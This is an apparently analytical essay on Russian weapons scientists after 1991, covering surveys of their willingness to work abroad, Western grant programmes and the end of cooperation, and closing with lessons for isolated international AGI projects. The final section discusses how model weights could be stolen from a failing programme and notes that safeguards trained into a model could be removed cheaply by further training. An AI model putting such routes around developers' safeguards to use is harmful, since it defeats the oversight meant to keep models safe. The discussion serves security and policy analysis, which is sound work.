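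Several other reports from these years have too little evidence behind them to count. Chinese sources said that Ukrainian experts had helped North Korea with a missile test in August 1998, and Russian sources said that Ukrainians were helping China. In both cases the source's country had reasons to blame someone else. Pikayev and Wolfsthal mention unconfirmed reports from 2000 that three experts from a former Soviet country had joined the Taliban.

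### Selling knowledge without moving

Schweitzer thought that short, officially approved trips abroad were the most likely way for information to leave Russia. A specialist could answer questions for pay during a week of meetings and then return to his family. Russian statistics for 1996, which exclude shorter trips, show 4,084 researchers of all kinds working abroad on contracts of more than three months. Schweitzer estimated that several hundred of them were in countries whose activities worried the West.

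A buyer could also hire Russians to work on a foreign project inside Russia. Tucker reports that foreign agents approached former biological weapons scientists with such offers, often using an ordinary business as cover. He also warns that scientists could be "moonlighting by modem", advising a foreign programme by e-mail or fax, or could sell copies of documents, but he gives no confirmed case. Pikayev and Wolfsthal add that such transfers would be hard to identify and stop.

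A state may be able to obtain weapons knowledge without an expert's consent. North Korean hackers later broke into NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian missile maker near Moscow, according to a Reuters investigation in the South China Morning Post. Reuters could not establish whether they took any data.

These methods work well for passing on drawings, data and answers to specific questions, but less well for tacit knowledge, which usually takes longer contact. The exception is training foreign students, who can spend years learning by doing in a Russian laboratory before going home. Counts of emigrants don't capture any of these methods.

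### Tikhonov's survey of nuclear and missile workers

The Russian sociologist Valentin Tikhonov surveyed the specialists about their lives and plans, and the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, published his results in 2001. He had studied the closed cities several times in the 1990s, and according to RFE/RL (2001) he could get into places that were still closed to Western scholars. His survey covered five nuclear cities (Sarov, Snezhinsk, Seversk, Zarechny and Trekhgorny) and three missile enterprises (in Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev). It included both design institutes and two of the warhead assembly plants.

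Tikhonov found that more than 62 per cent of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month, and that 6 per cent were interested in moving "any place at all". One respondent saw nothing wrong with working for whoever paid, since he would be "working, not robbing or killing". At the missile enterprises, between 40 and 55 per cent thought they earned a third to a half of what they should, and 21 per cent said they would work in another country's military complex.

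Three of his questions allow a rough comparison:

| | Nuclear cities | Missile enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with a second job | 58% | 28% |
| Living or economic conditions worse since 1992 | 89% | 67% |
| Would like to work abroad (nuclear) or emigrate (missile) | 14% | 25% |

The missile specialists were apparently less hard-pressed than the nuclear ones, yet more of them wanted to leave (last row). If poverty were the main reason for wanting to go abroad, more of the nuclear specialists should have wanted to leave. The missile workers lived in more open places, and may have had more contact with foreigners and a better idea of what jobs abroad would be like. The nuclear staff may also have been more careful about what they told an interviewer. The questions were also worded differently, so the comparison supports only a cautious conclusion.

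Wanting to work abroad is also very different from wanting to help a hostile government. Most of the 14 per cent would presumably have preferred Europe or America. Pikayev said in November 2001 that many scientists had left the closed cities but had gone to the West, according to Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001). The missile workers' answer about a foreign military complex is more worrying because it specifies the kind of work, though not the country.

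Later researchers had more trouble getting into the closed cities. In 2004 the FSB stopped a study of life in Ozersk and accused the sociologists from the Russian Academy of Sciences of espionage. It later dropped the charges, according to *Researchers accused of working for the CIA* (Alimov, 2004). People who live under such a service have good reason to tell a stranger that they would never work for a foreign power, so Tikhonov's figures may be too low.

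### Ball and Gerber's survey of 602 scientists

Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in a state such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq (Ball and Gerber 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*).

Minatom refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the sample includes nobody from VNIIEF or VNIITF. It covers people in fields that could be useful for weapons, only some of whom had done weapons work. Scientists who had done weapons work were no more or less willing to go than the rest, according to Ball's account in Ball and Gerber's December 2004 lecture, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing.

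Half of the respondents had received a Western grant, 12 per cent had applied and been turned down, and 38 per cent had never applied. Among those with a Western grant, 12 per cent were willing to move to one of the four states, compared with 25 per cent of everybody else. The conference abstract *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that grants from Russian sources made no such difference. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

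The gap of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, a random sample would have a margin of error of roughly six points either way. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the respondents came from only twenty institutes, and colleagues tend to resemble each other.

### Did Western grants make scientists less willing?

In the survey, grant holders were less willing to go, but they may have differed from other scientists before they got their grants. A scientist who writes to a Western funder probably already likes the idea of working with the West. Reviewers also favoured good proposals, and good scientists had better prospects at home. American officials turned down ISTC proposals from institutes with Iranian links, which may have kept some scientists who were willing to go out of the group of grant holders.

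The whole difference could have arisen from a modest difference in who applied for and won grants. The survey's percentages imply that about 111 of the 602 respondents were willing to work in Iran and 491 were not. About 36 of the willing (32 per cent) had Western grants, compared with about 265 of the unwilling (54 per cent). If those percentages were simply each group's chances of applying for and winning a grant, the survey would have found the same gap even if the grants had changed nobody's mind.

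The result for Russian grants is the best evidence against the simple version of this argument. Winning a Russian grant also takes ability, so if able scientists were simply less willing to leave, Russian grant holders should have been less willing too. But Western funders may still have attracted people who already preferred the West. The comparison also does not show which part of a Western grant mattered. Western grants may have paid more, or scientists may not have wanted to lose regular contact with Western colleagues.

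A more convincing test would compare scientists who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, as Ganguli did for the Soros grants. About 72 of Ball and Gerber's respondents had applied unsuccessfully, and they are a better comparison group than people who never applied. But the published percentage combines them with those who never applied, and 72 people are too few for a precise estimate.

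The State Department paid for the survey through the ISTC programme to evaluate its own support for Russian science, and Ball's employer ran similar projects. This does not make the results wrong, but respondents who hoped for another Western grant had a reason to give the answer the funders wanted. The grants plausibly had some effect, but a reduction by half is probably too high an estimate.

Stated willingness also predicts behaviour poorly. Schweitzer estimated that some 20,000 people from the nuclear complex had skills that might interest a hostile state. If a fifth of them had been ready to go, there would have been 4,000 candidates, but the public record contains the names of at most a handful of nuclear specialists. Saying they would consider a job did not commit respondents to taking it, and the job they had in mind may have been civilian. The survey could also have missed people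 who were prepared to sell documents from home but had no wish to live in Pyongyang, since they could truthfully have answered no.

### Why the known leakage was small

A sale appeared in the public record only if a buyer made an offer, the expert accepted it, the two evaded the police, and somebody found out. Each of the usual explanations applies to one or two of these steps.

We cannot tell from the number of known cases whether there were few offers, few experts who accepted, many sales stopped by the police, or many sales that never became public. Suppose buyers made 500 offers, one expert in ten accepted, the police stopped half of those sales, and one in five of the rest became public. There would be 25 completed sales and five known cases. If buyers made only 50 offers, one expert in five accepted, the police stopped half of those sales, and all the rest became public, there would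 also be five known cases, but only five completed sales. These numbers are invented, but the real ones are just as uncertain.

**Demand.** Few governments wanted this knowledge and had the money and organisation to use it. Domaradskij's experience suggests that even a willing seller could struggle to find a buyer. Governments seeking nuclear technology could also turn to the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold enrichment equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Price was unlikely to deter a buyer, since twenty Russian experts at the reported Iranian rate of $5,000 a month would have cost $1.2 million a year.

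In the early 1990s a common estimate in Washington was that foreign weapons programmes would want only 200 nuclear scientists, 200 rocket scientists and 100 chemical and biological scientists. Schweitzer considers this grossly wrong. He argues that most countries with weapons programmes already had leaders and were looking for specialists, engineers and technicians to solve particular problems. He estimates that 60,000 people had useful skills, 30,000 of them from aerospace. The recruitment in Miass fits his account better, since the recruiter was trying to hire dozens of people. So does an advertisement he found in 1993, in which a Hong Kong company offered "detailed files of hundreds" of former Soviet weapons experts. Six years later he still did not know whether anybody had hired them.

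**Patriotism and professional ethics.** Schweitzer believed that loyalty to Russia and to their institutes would keep most people at sensitive laboratories from responding to an unknown foreigner without official permission. His best example is a group of Moscow physicists who were repairing video recorders to survive and said they had refused offers from the Middle East. They needed money and had offers, so neither isolation nor a lack of buyers can explain their refusal. But the story relies on their own account.

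The 602 scientists generally expressed a strong sense of responsibility for the use of their research. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later analysis of the same survey, found that such norms were common but "far from universal", and weaker among the young. An incident in the nuclear complex also suggests that loyalty could not be relied on. In December 1998 the FSB announced that it had stopped a group of employees at a nuclear facility in the Chelyabinsk region from diverting 18.5 kilograms of radioactive material. Even a loyal expert might sell his skills if he believed that his government approved of the deal, as some of the Miass specialists may have believed.

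Tucker notes that few Russians wanted to leave their family and friends for an alien culture, even for more money. Staff in the closed cities could not afford to move even within Russia. These obstacles probably explain much of the low emigration from Sarov and Snezhinsk, although a foreign employer could have paid for the move, and North Korea was apparently ready to take whole families. They do not explain why an expert would refuse to sell advice from home.

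The security services stopped the Miass group and watched the nuclear cities closely. The known cases mostly involve missile and biological specialists, who were easier to reach, as one would expect if police control mattered. But the controls failed when firms forged documents, and they depended on officials' willingness to enforce them. Schweitzer warned that the security services might relax the rules if Moscow found the price attractive. The authorities prosecuted nobody after Russian missile parts reached Iraq in 1995.

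Foreign grants can explain at most part of why there was no mass exodus of weapons scientists. The ISTC made no grants until 1994, and the one newspapers had predicted for 1992 had not happened by then. Scientists may have stayed partly because they expected help, or because they thought the economic crisis would be short. The evidence from after 1994 is mixed. Biologists received little ISTC support at first, and Iran seems to have had some success recruiting them. But missile firms were still sending people to Iran in 1998, even though the ISTC had concentrated on nuclear and missile experts from the beginning.

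### What tacit knowledge can explain

Buyers who understood how much an expert had to leave behind at his institute would have made fewer offers to individuals and tried to hire groups, as North Korea did in Miass. Those who did not understand this may have paid for advice they could not use.

Tacit knowledge helps explain why leaks did limited damage more than why there were so few. It can even make experts more attractive to recruiters. Schweitzer thought that the core specialists were valuable for their years of practical experience in laboratories and on test ranges, which most countries lacked. The IAEA's foreign expert spent six years in Iran, which would have been long enough to teach by working alongside people. Iran still had no nuclear weapon when he left, which fits the argument that tacit knowledge limited the damage, but it also lacked enough enriched uranium, which alone would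 have prevented a bomb.

North Korea's missiles suggest that a poor and isolated country can overcome the barrier. If Schiller is right about Russian help, North Korea absorbed a good deal of it, probably because it had its own engineers and had been building missiles for years.

### How many transfers went undetected

Danilenko's case shows how long a transfer can stay out of public view. He began working in Iran around 1996, and the IAEA's report came out in 2011. The researchers who assessed the brain drain in 2000 and 2001, and Ball and Gerber in 2005, could not have counted him. The Moscow Times had earlier quoted a Russian assurance that "not a single specialist" with nuclear weapons secrets had left the country. A government could sincerely believe this after checking its emigration records, even while an expert was abroad on a civilian contract.

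Some kinds of knowledge also leave more visible traces. North Korea tests its missiles in the open, so foreign analysts can compare them with Soviet designs, but they can't photograph warhead calculations or the work inside a biological laboratory in the same way. Missiles may therefore be prominent among the known cases partly because missile transfers are easier to detect, and not just because missile specialists were more willing to sell their skills or less closely guarded.

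Better evidence would have to come from the individual steps by which knowledge could have leaked. The buyers' records would be the most useful because they could show how many people a government approached, how many refused, and what it learned from those who accepted. United Nations inspectors found one such document in Iraq in 1997, describing talks with an official Russian delegation about equipment that could serve a biological weapons programme. The files of the Russian security services would show how many attempts they stopped. A large number would suggest that police control limited the leaks, while a very small one would suggest that few experts tried or that the services missed most attempts. Interviews with people who had turned down an offer could help show whether they refused out of loyalty, fear or family ties. To judge the grants, researchers could repeat Ganguli's comparison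 for weapons scientists, using records of their later careers and foreign travel.

### Why one expert can matter more than the average

Even a programme that made the average scientist much less willing to sell might leave a large risk, because a buyer may need only one or two people. Suppose that 2,000 people could design a warhead and that each had a one in 1,000 chance of selling something important over a decade. If they decided independently, the chance of at least one sale would be about 86 per cent. Halving each person's chance would only reduce this to 63 per cent. If each person's chance started at one in 10,000, halving it would reduce the chance of at least one sale from 18 to about 10 per cent.

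Grants are therefore more useful when most people are already very unlikely to sell their knowledge. When the risk is higher, it makes more sense to focus on the few experts who know the most and have the best opportunities to sell it, including those who have retired or work for private firms. But Russia was unlikely to tell foreigners who these experts were, and a survey of 602 scientists would probably include none of them.

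## Russian recovery and the end of cooperation, 1999-2026

Russia's recovery did more than any foreign programme to end the wage crisis in the weapons institutes. By August 2010 the government felt secure enough to announce that it would leave the ISTC, and in December 2014 it ended nearly all its remaining nuclear security work with the United States. The institutes in Sarov and Snezhinsk outlasted the programmes that had helped them and now work for a government that their former funders regard as hostile.

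### How the money came back

The financial crash of August 1998 eventually made the wage bill easier to pay. Russia earned dollars from oil and gas but paid its scientists in roubles. The rouble lost more than half its dollar value within weeks, so each dollar of export income covered more than twice as many roubles of wages. World oil prices also rose sharply in 1999 and 2000 and kept rising for most of the decade.

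The scientists benefited later than the treasury did. Tikhonov's survey, published in 2001, found that most employees in the nuclear cities still earned less than $50 a month. Around 2011, WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* reported that funding for Russian science had risen since the 1990s, but that low pay and prestige still discouraged students from becoming scientists. That report describes Russian science in general, and the weapons institutes may have paid better.

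The Russian government's interest in new weapons revived while money was still very short. In April 1999, according to Bukharin, the Security Council reportedly decided to develop a new low-yield warhead for tactical use. The government's 1998 consolidation plan was meant to cut the defence workforce in the closed cities from about 75,000 to 40,000 by 2005. With the same wage budget, average pay could then have risen by almost 90 per cent.

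The plan would have cut the factories more deeply than the design institutes. Employment at the plants that made and assembled warhead components was due to fall from more than 40,000 to about 15,000, and the assembly plants in Sarov and Zarechny were to stop weapons work by 2003. Snezhinsk's nuclear workforce may have started shrinking early. Its nuclear enterprises had 9,500 staff in October 2000, while VNIITF alone had employed 11,000 in 1998. Sarov's nuclear enterprises, including the assembly plant, still had 21,500 staff in 2000, so there is no clear sign of a reduction.

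The nuclear industry's commercial income helped too. In 2007 the government turned Rosatom, Minatom's successor, into a state corporation. It then agreed to build nuclear power stations in Turkey, Belarus and other countries. Rosatom has kept the weapons institutes and the power business under one management, an arrangement Ryabev had thought critical for supporting weapons specialists in the 1990s. Outsiders do not know how much of its commercial profit Rosatom passes to the institutes.

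Foreign programmes can explain only a small part of the recovery. They supplied less than a tenth of either design institute's budget in 1996, when the Russian state was close to its poorest. By 2010 the ISTC had awarded more than $850 million in about 17 years, or roughly $50 million a year, spread across several countries and every kind of weapons expertise. Russia also chose to end the foreign grants, which it would have had a strong reason to keep if the institutes had still depended on them.

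The grants mattered more as temporary support until the recovery. Bukharin reports that about 7,000 leading researchers across Minatom's institutes took part in ISTC projects in 1998. The money reached them in the worst year of the crisis. Bunn and colleagues counted far fewer participants in the nuclear cities, about 1,000, probably because many of Minatom's institutes were in open cities.

### Too few successors

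While Western governments worried that weapons experts would leave Russia, the experts in its institutes were growing old, and hardly anyone was learning their work. Even if none of them sold secrets, this threatened Russia's ability to maintain its warheads.

The Soviet system had given the institutes first choice of graduates. Each year they sent the Ministry of Education a list of the specialties they needed, and the ministry assigned them top students from Moscow, Leningrad and regional universities, who had to stay for at least several years. By the early 1990s this system had collapsed.

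The institutes then turned to young people who had grown up in the closed cities. In 1991 Sarov's local college opened a special department where senior VNIIEF scientists taught. Its students could use the institute's laboratories and computers from their third year. About 180 young specialists joined VNIIEF in 1998, which Bukharin calls a dramatic improvement.

An intake of 180 recruits a year was still small. If everybody stayed for 40 years, it would sustain a staff of 7,200, but VNIIEF would have had 10,000 to 12,000 people even after the planned cuts. The real gap was probably narrower because many of the other jobs did not require a degree.

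Snezhinsk was in more trouble. Using age data from 1994, Bukharin calculated that without new recruits VNIITF would lose more than half its staff by 2005 and practically cease to exist in another ten years. The government wanted to cut VNIITF to about 6,000 people anyway, and retirements alone could have achieved most of that cut without dismissals. But they would have removed the most experienced people first and continued after the institute reached its target size. VNIITF was already short of specialists in theory and computation. An American official described a recent poll of high-school students in Snezhinsk, none of whom saw their future in the closed city.

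Estimates differ on which institute had the older staff. In the 1994 data, 55 per cent of researchers at VNIITF in Snezhinsk were over 50, compared with 35 per cent at VNIIEF in Sarov. Some Russian experts, however, put the average age of the workforce at 45 in Snezhinsk and 55 in Sarov. The 1994 figures cover only researchers, which may explain part of the difference. In Minatom's survey, more than 90 per cent of key positions were filled, but the survey included civilian nuclear sites, where recruitment may have been easier.

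Minatom tried several remedies. It negotiated an exemption from military service for graduates who came straight to its facilities, which Bukharin considers a strong incentive. But 69 Minatom facilities could offer the exemption, so it gave the weapons institutes no advantage over nuclear power stations. The ministry also planned to pay very high salaries to an elite of about 3,000 managers, scientists and designers, and it began archiving data from nuclear tests. It had little money for any of this in 1999. Between 1992 and 1997, its colleges and technical schools had received only a quarter of the funding they requested.

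The design of Russian warheads may have reduced the damage. Bukharin quotes two American specialists who wrote that Soviet designs used fissile material and explosives generously, and that the factories rebuilt each warhead before it aged enough to cause problems. Maintaining such an arsenal depends more on good engineers and skilled workers than on brilliant theorists, whose shortage would have mattered more for new designs.

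### Russia's exit from the ISTC

On 11 August 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia planned to withdraw from the ISTC. The announcement left 342 active projects in doubt for about nine months. In June 2011 Russia agreed to let every project with approved funding finish before giving the six months' notice required by the founding agreement, and said it would leave by 2015.

The ISTC moved its headquarters from Moscow to Nazarbayev University in Astana, Kazakhstan, in July 2015. The Astana Times' *ISTC Opens Headquarters in Kazakhstan* does not list Russia among the centre's parties at the opening.

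Some of Russia's reasons dated from the centre's beginnings. Officials and the security services had long disliked its tax-free status and suspected that it helped foreigners spy on Russian military and commercial research. Members of the Supreme Soviet had made similar complaints in 1993, but Russia needed the money then.

By 2010 Moscow could also argue that the centre had done its job. Science funding had increased, and most Soviet-era scientists had supposedly died or retired. The ministry that once needed help had become a corporation, Rosatom, that competed with the funders' nuclear industries. A columnist in the government newspaper Rossiiskaia Gazeta wrote that coordinating Russia's part in the ISTC had become a burden for Rosatom, which was now focused on commercial business.

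The claim about Soviet-era scientists looks exaggerated, at least for Sarov. About 65 per cent of VNIIEF's researchers were between 30 and 50 in 1994, so those still alive in 2010 were between 46 and 66, and many must have been below the retirement age of 60 for men. The claim about funding was much stronger, because an institute that could pay its staff did not need a foreign government to pay them.

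Tens of thousands of Russian scientists had received ISTC grants and wanted the centre to stay, but could not persuade the government. In her WMD Junction article, Lisa Bergstrom attributes this to scientists' wider loss of political influence. In 1986 half the members of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, had trained and worked as scientists or engineers. By 2011 veterans of the security services held many of the most powerful posts. The Russian Academy of Sciences could in theory have taken over from Rosatom as coordinator, but it showed little interest and lacked access to sensitive sites.

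The funders did not fight hard to keep the ISTC open either. Its executive director, Adriaan van der Meer, guessed that there would be "no great tear shed" if it closed, though he thought that perhaps there should be. Bergstrom defends the centre on the grounds that scientists who worked with foreigners had been some of Moscow's best advocates of arms control and had given outsiders a view into the weapons complex. This was a good argument for joint research, but it gave little reason to ask Russia to keep accepting what looked like aid.

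### The end of work on nuclear security

American help with protecting plutonium and enriched uranium lasted a little longer. The main agreement behind it expired in June 2013, and the two countries continued under a multilateral one. In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea and the United States imposed sanctions. That December the Russian government ended nearly all the cooperation, three years before the Americans had planned to hand over full responsibility. A few projects continued until their contracts ended, and some sites kept limited contacts without American money.

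Congress has made cooperation harder to resume. Since the 2015 fiscal year, the law has largely barred the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency from funding new work in Russia, although the energy secretary can waive the ban under certain conditions. Russia has also set conditions for resuming cooperation that the United States has been unwilling to meet.

GAO tried to find out in 2018 and 2019 how security at the Russian sites had changed since the Americans left. It interviewed American officials, laboratory staff who had worked there, and independent experts. The Russian government refused its request to interview anyone in Russia. The people it interviewed knew that Russia had improved some of its regulations, and saw signs that the sites were receiving money for security, though probably too little to replace the American contribution. They could say very little about conditions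 at any particular site.

The independent experts thought that Russian sites had probably kept up their defences against outsiders but were unlikely to be guarding adequately against theft by their staff. The size of the stock makes insider theft a difficult problem. A 2013 study put it at no less than 120 tonnes of plutonium and 617 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. As little as 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb, so an accounting error of 0.01 per cent in the plutonium stock could hide enough to make one.

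Outsiders also know less about the weapons workforce than they once did. Even in 1999, Bukharin thought that nobody outside Minatom, and possibly nobody inside it, had reliable data on the workers' ages and skills. But foreigners could then visit Sarov, talk to the directors and read about strikes in the local newspapers. If wages in Snezhinsk fell months behind today, foreign governments might still learn of it from intelligence or social media, but they would have few colleagues there to ask. GAO conducted its interviews before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the invasion made renewed access even less likely.

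### The two science centres in 2025 and 2026

The ISTC still exists, but it has become a general fund for scientific cooperation. Its board meeting in November 2024 included representatives from Armenia, the European Union, Georgia, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Norway, South Korea, Tajikistan and the United States. The centre has expanded into Africa, the Middle East and South Asia.

The ISTC's recent grants have little to do with weapons expertise. In December 2025 its board approved three projects with Japanese funding. Researchers at Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center will study how wild cereals adapt to radioactive contamination, and teams in Tajikistan and Armenia will look for cheaper ways to make hydrogen. Some of these scientists may have useful nuclear or chemical knowledge, but the project descriptions emphasise research and economic benefits.

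The centre's totals suggest the same change. It had funded about 2,700 projects and 76,000 scientists by about 2011. *Kazakhstan* (Angelieva, 2025), a presentation by the ISTC's executive director, gives more than 4,700 projects and 85,000 scientists. The first 2,700 projects involved about 28 scientists each, and the next 2,000 added only four or five each. The centre may have changed how it counts, or many of the same scientists may have worked on several projects. It may also have moved from employing large weapons teams to paying for smaller projects and training. Kazakhstan alone has had more than 50 projects in ten years, with over 1,500 participants and more than $100 million in funding, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *80th ISTC Governing Board Meeting in Tokyo* (2025).

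The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine has stayed closer to its original work, even during the war. In 2022 Russia's Defence Ministry accused it of distributing grants for American biological weapons research, which the centre and Western governments denied. The United States and the European Union used the centre to look for ways to support Ukrainian scientists displaced by the war. In September 2025 its board met in Moldova, with American representatives present, and approved $16.2 million for the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026).

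Four months later, on 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Ukrainian centre and 65 other organisations. His memorandum, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), tells government agencies to withdraw "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline. Science|Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations* (2026) notes doubts about whether a president can leave such bodies without Congress. The memorandum does not list the ISTC, but it says Trump's review of other organisations is continuing.

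The State Department justified the withdrawals in general terms, calling the 66 organisations redundant, wasteful or contrary to American interests. Few of the people who built Soviet weapons are still of working age, but the war has disrupted the lives of many younger Ukrainian scientists, some of whom may have skills that a weapons programme could use. The case for a small fund in Kyiv was probably stronger in 2026 than ten years earlier.

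The centre stayed open after the order came. The European Union still funds it, and in June 2026 it was carrying out a European project on biological safety at borders (STCU, *EU CBRN CoE Project 100 Strengthens Frontline Biosafety and Biosecurity Capabilities*, 2026). Under this project, five Moldovan agencies agreed on a common procedure for handling health hazards at border crossings. This work is useful, but it trains border officials and does not give weapons scientists an income.

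### Did the aid preserve a rival's weapons institutes?

Sarov and Snezhinsk are still closed cities, and Russia is developing new nuclear weapons. In March 2018 President Putin presented several new systems for delivering nuclear warheads. In August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range in northern Russia killed five specialists from VNIIEF who were working on an experimental engine with a radioactive power source.

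These developments give critics of the aid a stronger case than they had in the 1990s, when Russia was poor and fairly friendly. The grants went mainly to senior researchers, whose skills are the hardest for an institute to replace, and helped keep together expert teams that might otherwise have scattered. On this view, the United States and its allies paid to preserve a rival's design expertise during the one decade when it might have disappeared.

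Bukharin had recognised in 1999 that the people and equipment that keep old warheads safe, or take them apart, can also design new ones. He thought it was virtually impossible in many cases to guarantee that no American money reached warhead development, because the necessary inspections would be too intrusive. He still wanted American programmes to find and support the young specialists who would soon be running the complex.

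Defenders of the aid can point out that if the institutes had collapsed, Russia would still have had thousands of warheads and hundreds of tonnes of fissile material, with fewer competent people to look after them. Bukharin expected an unstable complex to increase the danger of leaks, and thought Russia would come under pressure to resume nuclear testing if it lost confidence in its warheads. The loss of some designers would probably not have disarmed Russia, since its factories could rebuild proven designs. Defenders can therefore accept that the aid helped the institutes and still consider this an acceptable downside of preventing a sale to Iran or North Korea.

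The amounts of money support the defenders' case. The grants could make a large difference to the families who received them, but keeping two institutes with some 30,000 staff open cost far more, and Russia paid nearly all of it. The grants could plausibly have removed a designer's need to sell secrets without determining whether the institute survived. The Russian government was determined to keep its arsenal and, with oil money, would probably have rebuilt the institutes without the grants, though perhaps more slowly and with less experienced staff. A researcher who was 40 in 1994 would be 72 in 2026, so most of today's designers must have spent much of their careers on Russian pay, even if grant holders taught some of them.

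But the grants were worth their cost only if they prevented sales, and the evidence that they did is weak. If almost no scientists would have sold their skills without the grants, the funders mainly paid for civilian research and some years of contact with Russian scientists, which had value but were not the programmes' purpose.

Help for retired experts would have avoided much of this argument, because the money would have gone to people who had weapons knowledge but no longer worked on Russian weapons. Bukharin estimated that about 5,000 of VNIITF's staff would be over 60 by 2005, and thought that health care and reliable pensions could make them less likely to share their knowledge. Supporting all 5,000 at the $500 a year each that VNIIEF's director had suggested would have cost $2.5 million a year, but none of the American programmes was designed for retired experts.

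## What the record implies for an isolated AI programme whose sponsor weakens

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would create workplaces rather like Sarov and Snezhinsk. A state or treaty organisation would bring leading researchers, their computers and their models into a few guarded, isolated sites. If the sponsor lost its money, members or authority, others would badly want the people and models it left behind. Nobody has publicly announced such a programme, so any account of how one would fail is an inference from the Soviet record and the published designs.

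### What the published proposals provide for

The closest match to a closed city is the consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most economically valuable work. The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Its computers would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. A non-compete clause would bar those who left from joining similar AI projects.

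The MAGIC paper cites the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, as evidence that a very large project can keep its secrets. This is a poor example because Klaus Fuchs was passing the project's secrets to the Soviet Union at the time.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project led by the United States with eight other founding members. It would hire one or more AI companies to do the work, and its members would ban all other frontier training in their territory. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them, and each would invest in proportion. Until other investors bought in, the United States would be supplying 78 per cent of the capital, so the project could go bankrupt if the US government changed its mind.

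Interest in such schemes is fairly broad. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project directly controlled by the US government, while *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that several countries would share.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments to stop frontier AI development. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would keep all large clusters of AI chips in monitored facilities and keep track of researchers who had worked in the restricted fields.

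The draft is one of the few AI proposals that draw on the programmes for Soviet weapons scientists. It cites the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment, and for using incentives as well as penalties with experts whom the treaty might put out of work. The ISTC is a good precedent for the incentives but a weak one for the monitoring, because it had no right to know what scientists did on the days it did not pay for. The draft also cites the 1992 visa law for Soviet scientists as a precedent for sheltering whistleblowers, although many of the law's places went unused.

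These designs contain few provisions for a failing sponsor. Neither MAGIC nor Forethought's draft treaty has a rule for what happens if members stop paying, leave or dissolve the project. Scher and colleagues' proposal does require a withdrawing country to give twelve months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. But the United States and China would at first fund the coalition's entire regular budget, and the articles on the budget and on withdrawal include no procedure for a coalition that cannot pay its inspectors.

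### Insolvency, break-up and loss of political support

A sponsor can fail in at least three ways, and the record since 1991 has an example of each. The last column of the table is inference.

| Failure | Closest case in the record | What the sponsor can still do | Likely early danger in an AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | Russia's late wages, 1993–1998 | Give orders and run the police, but not pay reliably | Unpaid staff sell access; managers rent out computers without asking questions |
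| Break-up | The end of the Soviet Union, 1991 | Nothing as a single body | Several members claim the models and the computers |
| Loss of political support | Russia's exit from the ISTC, announced in 2010 | Pay and enforce rules until a closing date | Many skilled people lose their jobs at once |

An insolvent AI programme would struggle to pay for electricity as well as wages. Scher and colleagues put the power use of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them would draw 70 megawatts for the chips alone, which would cost about $49 million a year at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. In 1998, power cuts switched off alarms at Russian nuclear sites while uranium was still stored there. A power cut at an AI site would also stop the computers, which would give some protection, but the stored copies of the models would survive.

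Unlike VNIIEF, an insolvent AI programme could rent out its chips to cover its payroll, as companies already do. The nearest Russian parallel is the sale of diluted uranium. Renting would give outsiders access to machines that the sponsor had meant to isolate, and a manager who was four months behind on wages might not look closely at what they were training.

Break-up would probably be the hardest failure to manage. The new republics could give up the Soviet warheads on their territory because a warhead is in only one place at a time. A country leaving an AI consortium could hand over its computers and secretly keep a copy of the models, and nobody could prove that it had deleted every copy.

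A loss of political support is easier to handle if the government gives notice. Russia gave approved ISTC projects time to finish, whereas the American order to leave the science centre in Ukraine set no deadline. A government that chooses to close an AI programme can still pay its staff and guard its buildings for another year, so it has less excuse for a disorderly closure. One kind of failure can also lead to another, as when the Soviet Union broke up and left Russia with closed cities it could not afford.

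### Stealing a model compared with stealing plutonium

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI, and whoever copies them has the model. As with fissile material, producing them takes most of the money and equipment. A good accounting system can detect the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium because that amount is missing from the store, but copying weights leaves the original intact, so there is no shortfall to detect.

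A thief could carry a large AI model on a portable drive. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them and cost about $500,000 in 2025. A buyer could therefore load the stolen model onto equipment that fits in one room.

The buyer could also alter the model through further training. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100 chips could perform 10^22 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) in about a week under favourable conditions. Their draft treaty would forbid further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in about ten weeks. Removing safeguards that the original developers had trained into the model would probably take much less computation.

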